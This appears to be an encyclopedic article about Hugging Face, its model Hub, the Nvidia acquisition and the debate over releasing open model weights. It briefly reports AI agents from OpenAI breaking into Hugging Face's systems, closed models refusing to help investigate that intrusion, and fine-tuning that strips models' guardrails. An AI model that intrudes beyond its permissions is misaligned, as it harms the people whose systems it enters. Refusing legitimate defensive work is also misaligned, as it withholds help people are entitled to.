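# Hugging Face: the open-model platform and its advocacy for open AI

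## What Hugging Face is and how its platform works

Hugging Face is an American company, with offices in New York and Paris, that runs the main website for sharing and downloading artificial intelligence (AI) models. The site, called the Hub, held more than 3 million public models in November 2026. The company also makes free software libraries that are standard tools in AI research. Its executives campaign for openly released models, which they argue make AI safer and prevent a few large firms from controlling it. Some people who work on AI safety think certain models are too dangerous to release this way, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. In September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

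### Open weights and open source

An AI model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program for combining them. Training adjusts the weights over many rounds until the model can predict text well or draw a picture that matches a caption. The finished weights are enough to run the model. Engineers also call weights parameters and measure a model's size by how many it has, so a "27B" model has 27 billion.

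A developer that trains a model can keep the weights private or publish them. OpenAI's leading GPT models are closed, which means the weights stay on the company's own servers and customers use the models through a website or a programming interface. The Chinese technology group Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download and run, which makes them open-weight models. The owner of a closed model can filter requests, ban a customer, correct a fault or withdraw the model, but a developer can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. A person who has a copy can keep private data on their own computer, retrain the model for a special purpose and count on it not to change suddenly.

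"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", though many people use the two as synonyms. The Open Source Initiative, the American non-profit that has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, change it and share it. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but need not publish the data itself. Some free-software advocates thought this too lenient. Meta, which had been calling its Llama models open source, objected that no single definition could fit AI.

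Few well-known models meet the definition. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the required account of its data. This omission does little to prevent changes to a model, since a developer can retrain an open-weight model without seeing the original data. But without the data, an outsider cannot easily check whether a model learned from private records or from the answers to the tests on which its developer reports high scores.

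Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, welcomed the 2024 definition and singled out its attention to training data, but the company's own publications apply "open source" much more widely. Its spring survey of the Hub, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026), groups OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma, whose makers have not published their training data, with OLMo, whose makers have. Developers also use the term inconsistently. In the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, a researcher who had collected records from the Hub to study the term expected a single audience to define it in a dozen different ways.

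### From a chatbot to the Hub

Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded the company in New York in 2016 to make a chatbot app for teenagers, and named it after the emoji of a smiling face with open hands. They released some of the chatbot's code, which turned out to be a better business than the app. In late 2018 Google published BERT, a model for analysing text that beat earlier ones on many tests, but the published version ran only on Google's own programming framework. Wolf and his colleagues soon produced a version for PyTorch, the framework that many researchers preferred. They then added models from other laboratories, and in 2019 the collection became the Transformers library, named after the network design that nearly all of these models share.

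The Transformers library removed much of the tedious work of trying a new model. Laboratories at the time usually released models as research code, with their own file layouts and their own methods of splitting text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. To try each model in another framework, a developer had to rebuild the network layer by layer, copy each block of weights into the right place and reproduce the tokenisation exactly. A small mismatch in tokenisation made the model's answers worse without producing an error message. With Transformers, the developer writes the model's name in a single line, and changes the name to try a different model. The library fetches a configuration file with the network's dimensions, builds the network from code it already contains, loads the weights and pairs them with the right tokeniser.

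That name is an address on the Hub, which explains much of the Hub's later dominance. The website began in 2019 as a way to distribute the PyTorch versions of BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025). Because the library loaded models from the Hub by default, laboratories that wanted people to use their models had a strong reason to put them there. Hugging Face has since added libraries for related tasks: PEFT for fine-tuning that takes less computing power, because it trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged; TRL for training a model on people's preferences between answers; and Diffusers for generating images. It has also trained its own models, including BLOOM and SmolLM.

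### One model's path through the Hub

To publish a model on the Hugging Face Hub, a laboratory opens a repository, a folder that records every change, and uploads the model's weights, configuration file and tokeniser. Anyone with a free account can do the same. Automatic scanners check for malicious code, but Hugging Face staff generally do not test what a model can do before it appears. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. It drew more than 13,000 "likes" from Hub users in its first month. No model had gained popularity on the site so fast, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a summary of the company's fall report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

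The repository's front page is the model card, where the laboratory describes what the model is for, what went into its training, how it scored on tests and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then mostly at Google, proposed such cards in 2019 as a standard form of disclosure, and Mitchell later joined Hugging Face. Labels at the top of the card give the model's language, its licence and any earlier model it builds on, and the Hub's search relies on them. The system's weakness is that the laboratory writes its own card, which may be twenty careful pages or two lines, and Hugging Face does not verify it.

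A model's licence sets the terms for using it. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba uses for many Qwen models, permits almost any use, change or sale. Meta's Llama licences require a company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and a separate policy forbids a list of harmful uses. The Hub displays the licence but leaves enforcement to the developer, who will seldom know who has broken it.

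A laboratory that wants to know who downloads its model can make it a gated model. Users must then log in, share their username and email address with the laboratory, and accept its terms before downloading. The laboratory can add questions to Hugging Face's form, such as the user's employer or intended use, and can approve requests automatically or review each one by hand. Once a user has downloaded the files, gating does not prevent them from running the model offline or passing the files to a friend.

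Then other people change the model. Some fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, such as legal questions or conversations in Danish. Others merge its weights with those of a related model. The most common change may be quantisation, a form of compression that stores each weight less precisely. Using four bits per weight instead of sixteen shrinks the 54 gigabytes to about 14, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Each derivative model gets its own repository and card, and its maker can choose to gate it. A restriction on the original therefore does not automatically apply to the copies, whatever the licence requires. Most of this work happens outside the laboratory that made the original. By the summer of 2026 the Hub held 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, and Qwen's own team had made only 54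 of them, according to the AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

Many people try models without downloading anything. They use a Space, a small web application that runs on Hugging Face's computers, or a box on the model's page that sends their question to one of several hosting companies. Software now also uses the Hub directly. According to 凤凰网's report on the fall figures, about one in seven new repositories in September 2026 came from a program that identified itself as an AI agent. Agents created 6,500 Spaces that month, up from about 3,000 in April.

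### How the company earns money

Public repositories and downloads are free. Hugging Face charges organisations for private workspaces with finer access controls, rents out computing power by the hour, and runs models on dedicated servers for companies that do not want to manage their own. It also sells extra storage, individual subscriptions and, since buying the French firm Pollen Robotics in April 2025, robots. More than 30 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had verified accounts by the time of Hugging Face's March 2026 survey, though an account can be free.

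Investors put $15 million into Hugging Face in 2019, $40 million in 2021 and $100 million in 2022. In August 2023 they put in another $235 million, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. The investors in that round included Salesforce, Google, Nvidia and two of Nvidia's competitors in chips, AMD and Intel. Several rivals now owned parts of the company, which gave each of them some assurance that it would not favour another. Its reported revenue for 2025 was $150 million, and it had about 250 employees.

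### What people download, and from whom

The company publishes figures about the Hub several times a year. Its fall 2026 report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), appeared on 30 November. The Hub then held more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, and users had created about 2 million new repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of the year.

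Most of these models are rarely downloaded. *State of Open Models in 2026*, by theCUBE Research, gives figures for the first seven months of the year that match Hugging Face's summer report of 14 August. In total, 85.6 per cent of models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times since their release, while 1.5 per cent of repositories, or about 44,000 of the 2.96 million models then on the Hub, accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. In March, Hugging Face had put the share with fewer than 200 downloads at only about half. The March and summer reports both show that a small minority of models receives nearly all downloads, but they must count differently, because the share could not have risen so far even if every model added since March had gone unused.

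The most downloaded models also tend to be small. Among models that state their size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters accounted for 83 per cent of all-time downloads as of the summer report, and those above 100 billion for about 1 per cent. One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model several years old that converts sentences into lists of numbers so that search engines can compare their meanings. It was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months but had only 5,156 likes. Of the 25 most downloaded models in that period, thirteen dated from 2022 and none from 2026.

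These download counts need careful reading, because a download is only a request for a file. The Hub generally counts each request for a model's configuration file. A server that restarts every hour and checks for its model each time can add 24 to the day's count, while a company that copies a model once and serves a million customers from the copy adds one. Hugging Face warned in March that automated systems inflate the counts of small models. Using a stricter measure, Longpre and colleagues found 1.7 billion unique downloads for the entire Hub over its history, barely more than the raw count for all-MiniLM in seven months. The counts also understate use of the largest models, which few people can run at home and most users reach through a hosting company. The AI Wire, citing the summer report, notes that Hub figures leave out that kind of use, along with private installations. The figures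 are a fair guide to what developers build with, but a much weaker guide to how many people a model reaches or what those people do with it.

Chinese developers lead on several measures. Their models took 41 per cent of downloads in the year before the March 2026 survey, more than those of any other country, and had also passed American models in total downloads. About half of all downloads over the previous four years went to models by individuals or scattered groups with no clear nationality, so national shares depend somewhat on how those downloads are assigned. The gap in model size is wider. theCUBE Research reports that from January to July 2026 the largest new Chinese open-weight model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while in five of those seven months the largest American one had fewer than 130 billion. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters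 were adaptations of Chinese models.

Qwen is the usual starting point for such adaptations. The summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 derivative models built on Qwen, 4.7 times as many as on Meta's Llama, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. The total had passed 170,000 by the fall report, roughly in line with that pace. A looser count, which includes every model labeled Qwen, had already exceeded 200,000 in March. American and European firms have recently been releasing more models. Inkling-2-Mini, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, received 6,921 likes in 13 days in the fall of 2026, a record for a Western model, but ranked only seventeenth on the Hub's list of most-liked models.

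### The sale to Nvidia

In 2025 Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued the company at $7 billion. According to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Delangue himself approached Nvidia a year later. Huang announced the purchase on 3 September 2026, and *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) gives the price as $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion of that is cash for shareholders, and up to $1 billion is stock to retain employees. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times the company's yearly revenue, a multiple that present earnings don't explain. Nvidia would get the place where developers choose their models, and with it some influence over the hardware on which they run them.

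Huang promised that Hugging Face will keep its name and remain open to models from every developer. He also promised that users will still be able to choose their own software frameworks, cloud companies and chips, and will not need Nvidia hardware to build on the Hub or deploy models through it. These commitments rule out shutting out competitors, the crudest form of abuse.

An owner could still tilt the Hub in subtler ways while keeping every promise in the announcement. Huang set no period for the promises and named nobody outside Nvidia who could enforce them. He did not mention the order in which the Hub's search presents models, the prices of its paid services, or which company's chips the libraries will support first and best. Nor did he say who at Nvidia may see 18 million users' download records, which would be valuable to a firm that sells hardware to many of them. He did offer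 Nvidia's help with evaluating models, though Nvidia is by his own account the site's largest contributor, with more than 500 models. It is less clear how much more Nvidia could gain from tilting the Hub. According to the fall report, developers of about half the leading models do not disclose their training hardware, and models tied to Nvidia's chips make up 41.6 per cent of the total, so Nvidia already accounts for most of the models whose hardware is disclosed.

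The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to harm rivals, according to a Reuters report of 28 October 2026. The report, relayed in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), cites two unnamed people. The department and Nvidia declined to comment, and Hugging Face did not respond. The inquiry is at an early stage, and the department may still approve the deal. But it has been investigating Nvidia's conduct for years, including whether the company pressured buyers of its chips, so it already knows a good deal about Nvidia. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. In early December 2026 Hugging Face was still an independent company.

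## The case Hugging Face makes for open models

Delangue made Hugging Face's case for open models to the US House Science Committee on 22 June 2023. *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023) contains most of the claims the company still makes. He also said that open research had driven recent progress in AI and served American interests, according to VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned*.

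### The claims

Outsiders can test a model properly if they can download it. Someone who uses a closed model sees only its answers, and the owner may change the model between tests. A researcher with the weights can repeat a test as often as they like, record what happens inside the network, and retrain the model to see how it behaves without the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Delangue argued that closed systems are often inaccessible to auditors and democratic institutions, and can hide illegal or harmful data. To expose such data, a developer would have to publish the training data as well as the weights.

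Delangue's evidence included a Stanford University study that scored ten AI developers against a draft of the European Union's AI Act. BigScience, a research project that Hugging Face had led, came first with 36 of 48 points, while Anthropic and two other companies scored less than a quarter. Many of the points were for disclosure, such as describing the training data, so an open project was likely to do well. The study did not test whether BigScience's model was less likely to cause harm.

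Delangue also thinks openness prevents a few companies from controlling AI. He told the committee that a handful of rich organisations dominated the field and gave others little access, even to systems that drew on open research. By August 2026 he was blaming this secrecy for America's lag in open models. He said Chinese laboratories build on one another's published work, while the big American ones are "building in silos". *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) calls the argument convenient for a company whose business is hosting open models, but hard to dismiss. Still, downloading a model does not give anyone the computers to train the next one. Delangue addressed that separately in his testimony by supporting a national pool of computing power for American researchers.

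Hugging Face also cites privacy and adaptability as reasons to favour open models. A hospital that runs its own model, for example, can summarise patient records without sending them to another company. Delangue told Congress that people in different professions would discover where AI helps them by experimenting with and fine-tuning models.

Safety researchers also need access to model weights. Delangue's example was a watermark for AI-written text, which researchers at the University of Maryland tested on OPT, an open-weight model from Meta. Before the model picks each word, a program uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into two lists, then slightly raises the odds of the words on one of them. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector that can recreate the lists will find more of the favoured words than chance would explain. The method needs the model's probabilities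 for every possible next word, which companies seldom provide in full for closed models. Openness also makes the watermark less useful, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch it off.

Since the summer of 2026, Delangue has also argued that open models help defenders. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that July, and Hugging Face's staff investigated with an open-weight model because closed ones refused to process the evidence. In an August interview, which CBS News published as *Transcript* (2026), he said the world is safer when attackers and defenders have similar capabilities. He added that stopping companies from releasing models "doesn't really work", since the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. A rule that covered only releases would not have applied to them. But releasing such models would also give them to attackers, so Delangue's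 argument works only if defenders use them at least as quickly.

He was more cautious in 2023, when he told Congress that a fully open system can attract malicious actors. He recommended documentation, gated access for sensitive models and moderation by users. In 2026 he called for a new legal duty to disclose cyberattacks by AI agents. Companies would publish the instructions their engineers gave the agent and the steps it took, so others could work out what had gone wrong.

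### BLOOM

Hugging Face's largest attempt to prove its case was BLOOM, a language model that volunteers in the BigScience project built in public and released in July 2022. At the time, most large language models belonged to companies that kept them private. When BigScience began, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing such models, according to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan et al., 2022).

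Hugging Face and a group of language researchers from France started BigScience after winning a public grant of time on Jean Zay, a French state supercomputer near Paris. The organisers valued the grant at about €3 million. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds of them contributed. They included linguists, lawyers and philosophers as well as engineers, and worked in 30 groups. The final training run took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia chips. It produced a model with 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, the OpenAI model that had set the standard in 2020.

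BLOOM's training data, ROOTS, contains 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. The organisers began with eight widely spoken languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing. At hackathons, volunteers and groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, identified 252 sources. Fluent speakers also set the filters that removed spam in each language. Le Scao and colleagues wanted to avoid the mistakes of earlier projects. One had used a list of banned words to remove pornography, which also removed writing by gay people and writing in African American English.

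The amount of text in ROOTS varied widely across its 46 languages. English made up about 30 per cent. The Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, totalled 0.4 gigabytes, or less than a thirtieth of 1 per cent. For Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, the volunteers had 170 kilobytes, about as much text as a novella.

BigScience also tried to treat the owners and subjects of its data better than other developers did. Its members designed an international organisation in which the owners of texts would sign agreements with the institutions that stored them, but they could not set it up before training began. Instead, they asked permission where they could, for example from the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept each source separate until late in the processing so that they could trace it. They published 223 of the 498 component datasets, holding back the rest over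 licences, privacy or agreements with the owners, and invited researchers to apply for access to the whole. Asking permission was impractical for the roughly 38 per cent of ROOTS that came from OSCAR, a collection of web pages gathered by an automatic crawler, but the team did remove the personal details it could find there, such as social security numbers.

The published account of BLOOM's carbon footprint is unusually complete. Training used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity. On France's mostly nuclear grid, which emits 57 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that produced about 25 tonnes. The team added 11 tonnes for manufacturing the equipment and 45 for the cluster's idle power use, for a total of 81. This total excludes trial runs and testing, which accounted for 63 per cent of the emissions from the project's computing. Meta's OPT, a model of almost the same size, used a quarter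 less electricity but emitted about 70 tonnes because its grid was dirtier.

Other researchers have been able to check these figures. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) applied a standard formula to BLOOM's computing hours and electricity grid and got 27 tonnes, close to the team's own 25. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated 220 tonnes, nearly three times the published total, because its method assumed a different location and mix of electricity. Outsiders must rely on such assumptions when a developer publishes nothing.

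BigScience released BLOOM under a Responsible AI License, which lets anyone use, change and share the model but forbids thirteen kinds of use. Users may not employ it to harass people, give medical advice, help decide asylum or criminal cases, or publish its text without saying that a machine wrote it. Anyone who shares a derivative model must pass on the same restrictions. The licence is meant to combine openness with some control, but breaches are as hard to discover as with any other model licence, and criminals are unlikely to follow the terms. Because of the restrictions, BLOOM does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

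In Stanford's tests, BLOOM performed about as well in English as the original GPT-3, which was then two years old, and worse than newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It did better than OPT at summarising text in several languages. One likely reason for its weakness is that it was trained on too little text, 366 billion tokens, or about two for each parameter. During its training, researchers at DeepMind published evidence that about twenty per parameter would be better, but BigScience could add only 25 billion repeated tokens in response. Seven months after BLOOM's release, Meta reported that its 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat GPT-3 on most tests. BLOOM is good evidence that a public collaboration can train a very large model and document it well, but weak evidence that it can keep up with the leading companies.

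### Smaller models with more of the recipe

Hugging Face's next big collaboration was BigCode, which it founded with the software company ServiceNow in 2022 to build models that write computer code. BigCode collected source code whose licences allow reuse with few conditions, and made a website, *Am I in The Stack?*, where programmers could look up their work and ask for its removal from the training data. BigCode released its first large model, StarCoder, in May 2023. The model had 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 1 trillion tokens in more than 80 programming languages. It solved 33.6 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a common programming test, compared with 33.5 per cent for an early OpenAI model that had powered GitHub's coding assistant.

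The opt-out was better than what commercial developers offered most programmers, but it put the burden on people who might never hear of the project. A request also had no effect on models already trained on the code. BigCode could remove the files from later versions of the dataset, and it told other users in its terms to switch to the latest version.

In 2024 Hugging Face released FineWeb, a cleaned collection of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of the public web. The team trained small models on differently filtered versions to see which filters helped, and published the results and code. Companies usually keep such findings secret, because the choice of data can matter as much as the design of the network.

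SmolLM3, released in July 2025, combined several of these elements. It has only 3 billion parameters, but Hugging Face trained it on 11.2 trillion tokens, about 3,700 per parameter, using 384 chips for 24 days. The company published the weights, the data mixture for each stage, the training settings and the code. In the company's own tests, the model beat others of similar size from Meta and Alibaba and came close to some with 4 billion parameters. A well-funded university could repeat the training, though it would need about 220,000 hours of chip time. SmolLM3's Apache 2.0 licence has no list of forbidden uses, so by then Hugging Face was no longer attaching BLOOM's restrictions to all its models.

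Hugging Face's Open-R1 project tested how much outsiders could reconstruct of a model's training when the developer hadn't fully disclosed it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and published its weights and a technical report but not the training data or code. Within days, Hugging Face announced that it would rebuild the missing parts in three steps. It would first train small models on R1's written reasoning, then reproduce the trial-and-error training that had taught R1 to reason, and finally run the whole process starting with a model not yet trained to reason.

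By May 2025 the team had completed the first step. It had published 350,000 checked examples of reasoning in mathematics, science and code, and a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched DeepSeek's own model of that size. It had not reproduced R1 itself. The project therefore supports a modest version of the case for openness. DeepSeek's weights and report let outsiders recover a useful part of its method, but the most expensive part was much harder to copy.

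### Release as a range of options

Openness in projects like these is a matter of degree. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI before leading policy at Hugging Face, proposed a scale for it in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). At the closed end, only the developer can use a model. At the next levels, the developer releases it in stages, lets people use it on a website, or offers a programming interface that other software can call. After that, people can download the model, and at the open end they also get its data, code and documentation. Solaiman placed GPT-3 at the programming interface level, OPT among the downloadable models and BLOOM at the open end.

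Each move towards the open end brings in more people and more scrutiny but weakens the developer's control. Solaiman argued that the right point depends on the system and its risks, and that every point requires safeguards.

In practice, a developer can only make a model more open over time, because it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. It watched for misuse before publishing each larger version and could have stopped at any stage.

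### Lobbying in Brussels and Washington

Hugging Face has mainly urged governments not to regulate people who share models as if those people were selling finished products. In July 2023 it joined GitHub, Creative Commons, EleutherAI and two other groups in publishing *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They asked European lawmakers to state that publishing a component in a public repository does not in itself create legal duties, and to set requirements for large models in proportion to the risk.

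The final Act of 2024 gave them much of this. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free licence, with its weights and information about its design and use, does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires of others. It must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover the models that safety researchers worry about most, those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. It also does not apply to developers who charge for a model. In guidance from July 2025, the European Commission also excluded licences that limit the number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do.

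These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The French government and the French start-up Mistral also pressed for lighter rules, so Hugging Face and its partners can claim only part of the credit for them.

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked whether the government should restrict open weights. Hugging Face, one of hundreds of respondents, argued for keeping open weights available. In July the NTIA recommended that the government impose no restrictions for the time being, but collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. In March 2025 Hugging Face wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing a national AI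 plan, and asked the government to support open research, efficient smaller models and security through transparency. The plan, published in July, encouraged open-source and open-weight AI.

The broadest statement of the case came a year later in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. It urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. The letter began with 25 signatories. By 2 August it had 235, including OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). A later list has about 270, including Hugging Face and Google, so early reports that OpenAI and Google had not signed are out of date. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position.

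The signatories repeat most of Delangue's claims and add that businesses could save money by using cheap specialised models for routine work and paying for the most advanced only when they need them. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and cannot easily trace modified versions. They answer that closed models can also fail or leak, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also defend distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) as a normal technique that lawmakers should not confuse with theft.

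The number of signatures shows that the position has wide support in the industry, but not that it is correct. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to people who run open models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent them computers. The letter also doesn't commit anyone to releasing anything, so OpenAI could sign it and keep its best models closed.

### Disagreement within the company

Hugging Face's researchers are sometimes less optimistic than Delangue, its chief executive. He has briefed reporters alongside Solaiman and Margaret Mitchell, the company's chief ethics scientist, as Palazzolo describes in *Hugging Face CEO on What Comes After Transformers*. In February 2025 Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*.

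Mitchell and colleagues rank AI agents by how much control people hand over to them. At the lowest level, a program written by a person decides every step and the model only processes text. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use, and then also whether to continue or stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without human limits. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level because a mistake can spread through more actions before anyone notices. In one of their examples, American computers falsely reported in 1980 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching, and people prevented a disaster by checking other evidence. They accept that less autonomous agents can be useful and recommend keeping a person able to intervene.

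Their objection applies to open and closed systems alike, and it is in tension with some of Hugging Face's own products. Weeks before the paper appeared, the company released smolagents, a library for building agents that act mainly by writing and running code. Developers who use the library decide whether to confine such an agent to a secure environment, which would keep it below the top level of autonomy.

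Delangue speaks more calmly about autonomy. When CBS News asked him whether developers had lost control, he blamed engineering mistakes and compared an AI agent to a dishwasher, which people also leave running unsupervised. The comparison leaves out the distinction that matters most to Mitchell and colleagues. A dishwasher follows a fixed cycle that an engineer chose, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face chose many of their own steps.

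At a WIRED event in Miami on 5 November 2026, Delangue put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at close to zero, according to Sina's *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (2026). He said the real danger was a few companies developing advanced models in secret. Jornal 24 Horas' *O risco da IA para a humanidade é ‘próximo de zero’* (2026), which draws on WIRED's report, adds that he thought many other things could destroy the world. He also warned that a few companies could end up controlling most AI because they tend to accumulate talent, computing power and capabilities.

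Mitchell and her colleagues do not estimate the chance of extinction, so a person could agree with both them and Delangue. But to deal with dangerous agents, Delangue wants more people to have access to powerful models and companies to report accidents, while Mitchell and her colleagues want developers not to build the most autonomous agents.

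## The case for testing and restricting open weights

Most critics of open weights accept the benefits that Hugging Face claims for them. They object to releasing a small number of very capable models, because publishing the weights removes most ways to correct a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an independent account of the risks. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, and Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that reviewed it.

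### What a developer gives up

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model it has published can only release a corrected version and hope people switch to it. Hugging Face can delete a model from the Hub, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still get a copy from someone who kept one. Faults also pass into derivative models, whose makers may never hear of the correction.

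The developer also can't see how people use the model on their own computers, so it can't watch for signs of an attack. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, made this point in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It wrote that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", although its own researchers need open weights for some of their safety work.

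Someone who has the weights can also remove a model's guardrails by training it further. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes accidentally weakens a model's refusals. Researchers have also stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. But with open weights the process is far cheaper and nobody can reverse it, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

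Developers do have some defences. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model without guardrails contains less harmful knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering was ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added later, though it may also remove some useful knowledge. OpenAI used some protective techniques on its GPT-OSS models and reported that versions retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how well such defences would work against a real attacker.

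Supporters of open models, including the signatories of the July 2026 letter, reply that closed models can also fail or leak. A thief who stole a closed model's weights could remove its guardrails as easily as anyone with an open model, and would probably have a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025. These dangers are a good reason to distrust claims that closed models are safe, but they don't give the developer of an open model any more control over it.

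### Marginal risk

The main reply to the critics is that a government should consider only a release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what closed models and other existing tools already make possible. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model deprives honest users of it without protecting anyone.

Bengio and colleagues think this is the right kind of question but hard to answer, partly because small increases add up. If each new model makes a certain attack 5 per cent easier than the last one did, no single release looks alarming beside its predecessor, but after fifteen releases the attack is about twice as easy. The answer also depends on which model is used for comparison. An open model may be no more capable than a closed one and still add risk if the closed one refuses to help and its owner watches for people who try to get around the refusals.

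### Attackers and defenders

Delangue's argument that open models help defenders is strongest in cybersecurity. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) points out that guardrails can stop legitimate security work, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to help investigate the July intrusion. Restrictions on American models also do little to limit foreign ones. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who helped design American export controls, have argued that such restrictions handicap American defenders without slowing the spread of cyber capabilities.

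AISI gives one reason to keep some delay between closed and open models: when a new hacking ability appears first in closed models, defenders with access to them have some months to find and fix weaknesses before an open model offers the same ability to everyone. The benefit depends on who has access and whether they use the time. A small company without access to the best closed models gains little from the delay unless its software suppliers fix the weaknesses for it.

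Wider access to models may help defenders much less in biology than in software. A software company can patch a flaw within days of finding it, but a new vaccine needs trials, factories and distribution. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone create a pandemic quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example of a fast response is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced Covid-19 vaccines.

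Amodei presents this as a worry about what future models may be able to do. There is little independent evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. They add that AI could help detect outbreaks and develop treatments faster. Still, someone who accepts Delangue's argument for cybersecurity need not accept it for biology, where defenders cannot respond as quickly as they can in software.

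### Withholding the most dangerous models

Some critics want developers to keep a model's weights private if the model passes a certain level of danger. One of the clearest statements of this view comes from Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Beijing company that develops and publishes the GLM models. They accept the critics' account of what a developer gives up by releasing weights.

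Tse and colleagues propose a wider margin of safety for open models. A developer would test for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and would take precautions at weaker signs of danger than for a closed model, because a closed model's filters and access limits can reduce the risk after release. Tse and colleagues leave out the danger that a model will escape human control, because they find no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse.

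Z.ai had already faced such a decision. On 14 August 2026 it said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing and strengthening because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI had signed the July letter less than a month before, which shows that the signatories had settled little about the most capable models.

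A two-week delay gives selected security firms time to prepare, but it can't make later misuse reversible. It also leaves the decision to a company that wants people to adopt its model.

### Anthropic's proposal

Amodei wants governments to require the testing. He set out his position in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, after critics accused the company of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

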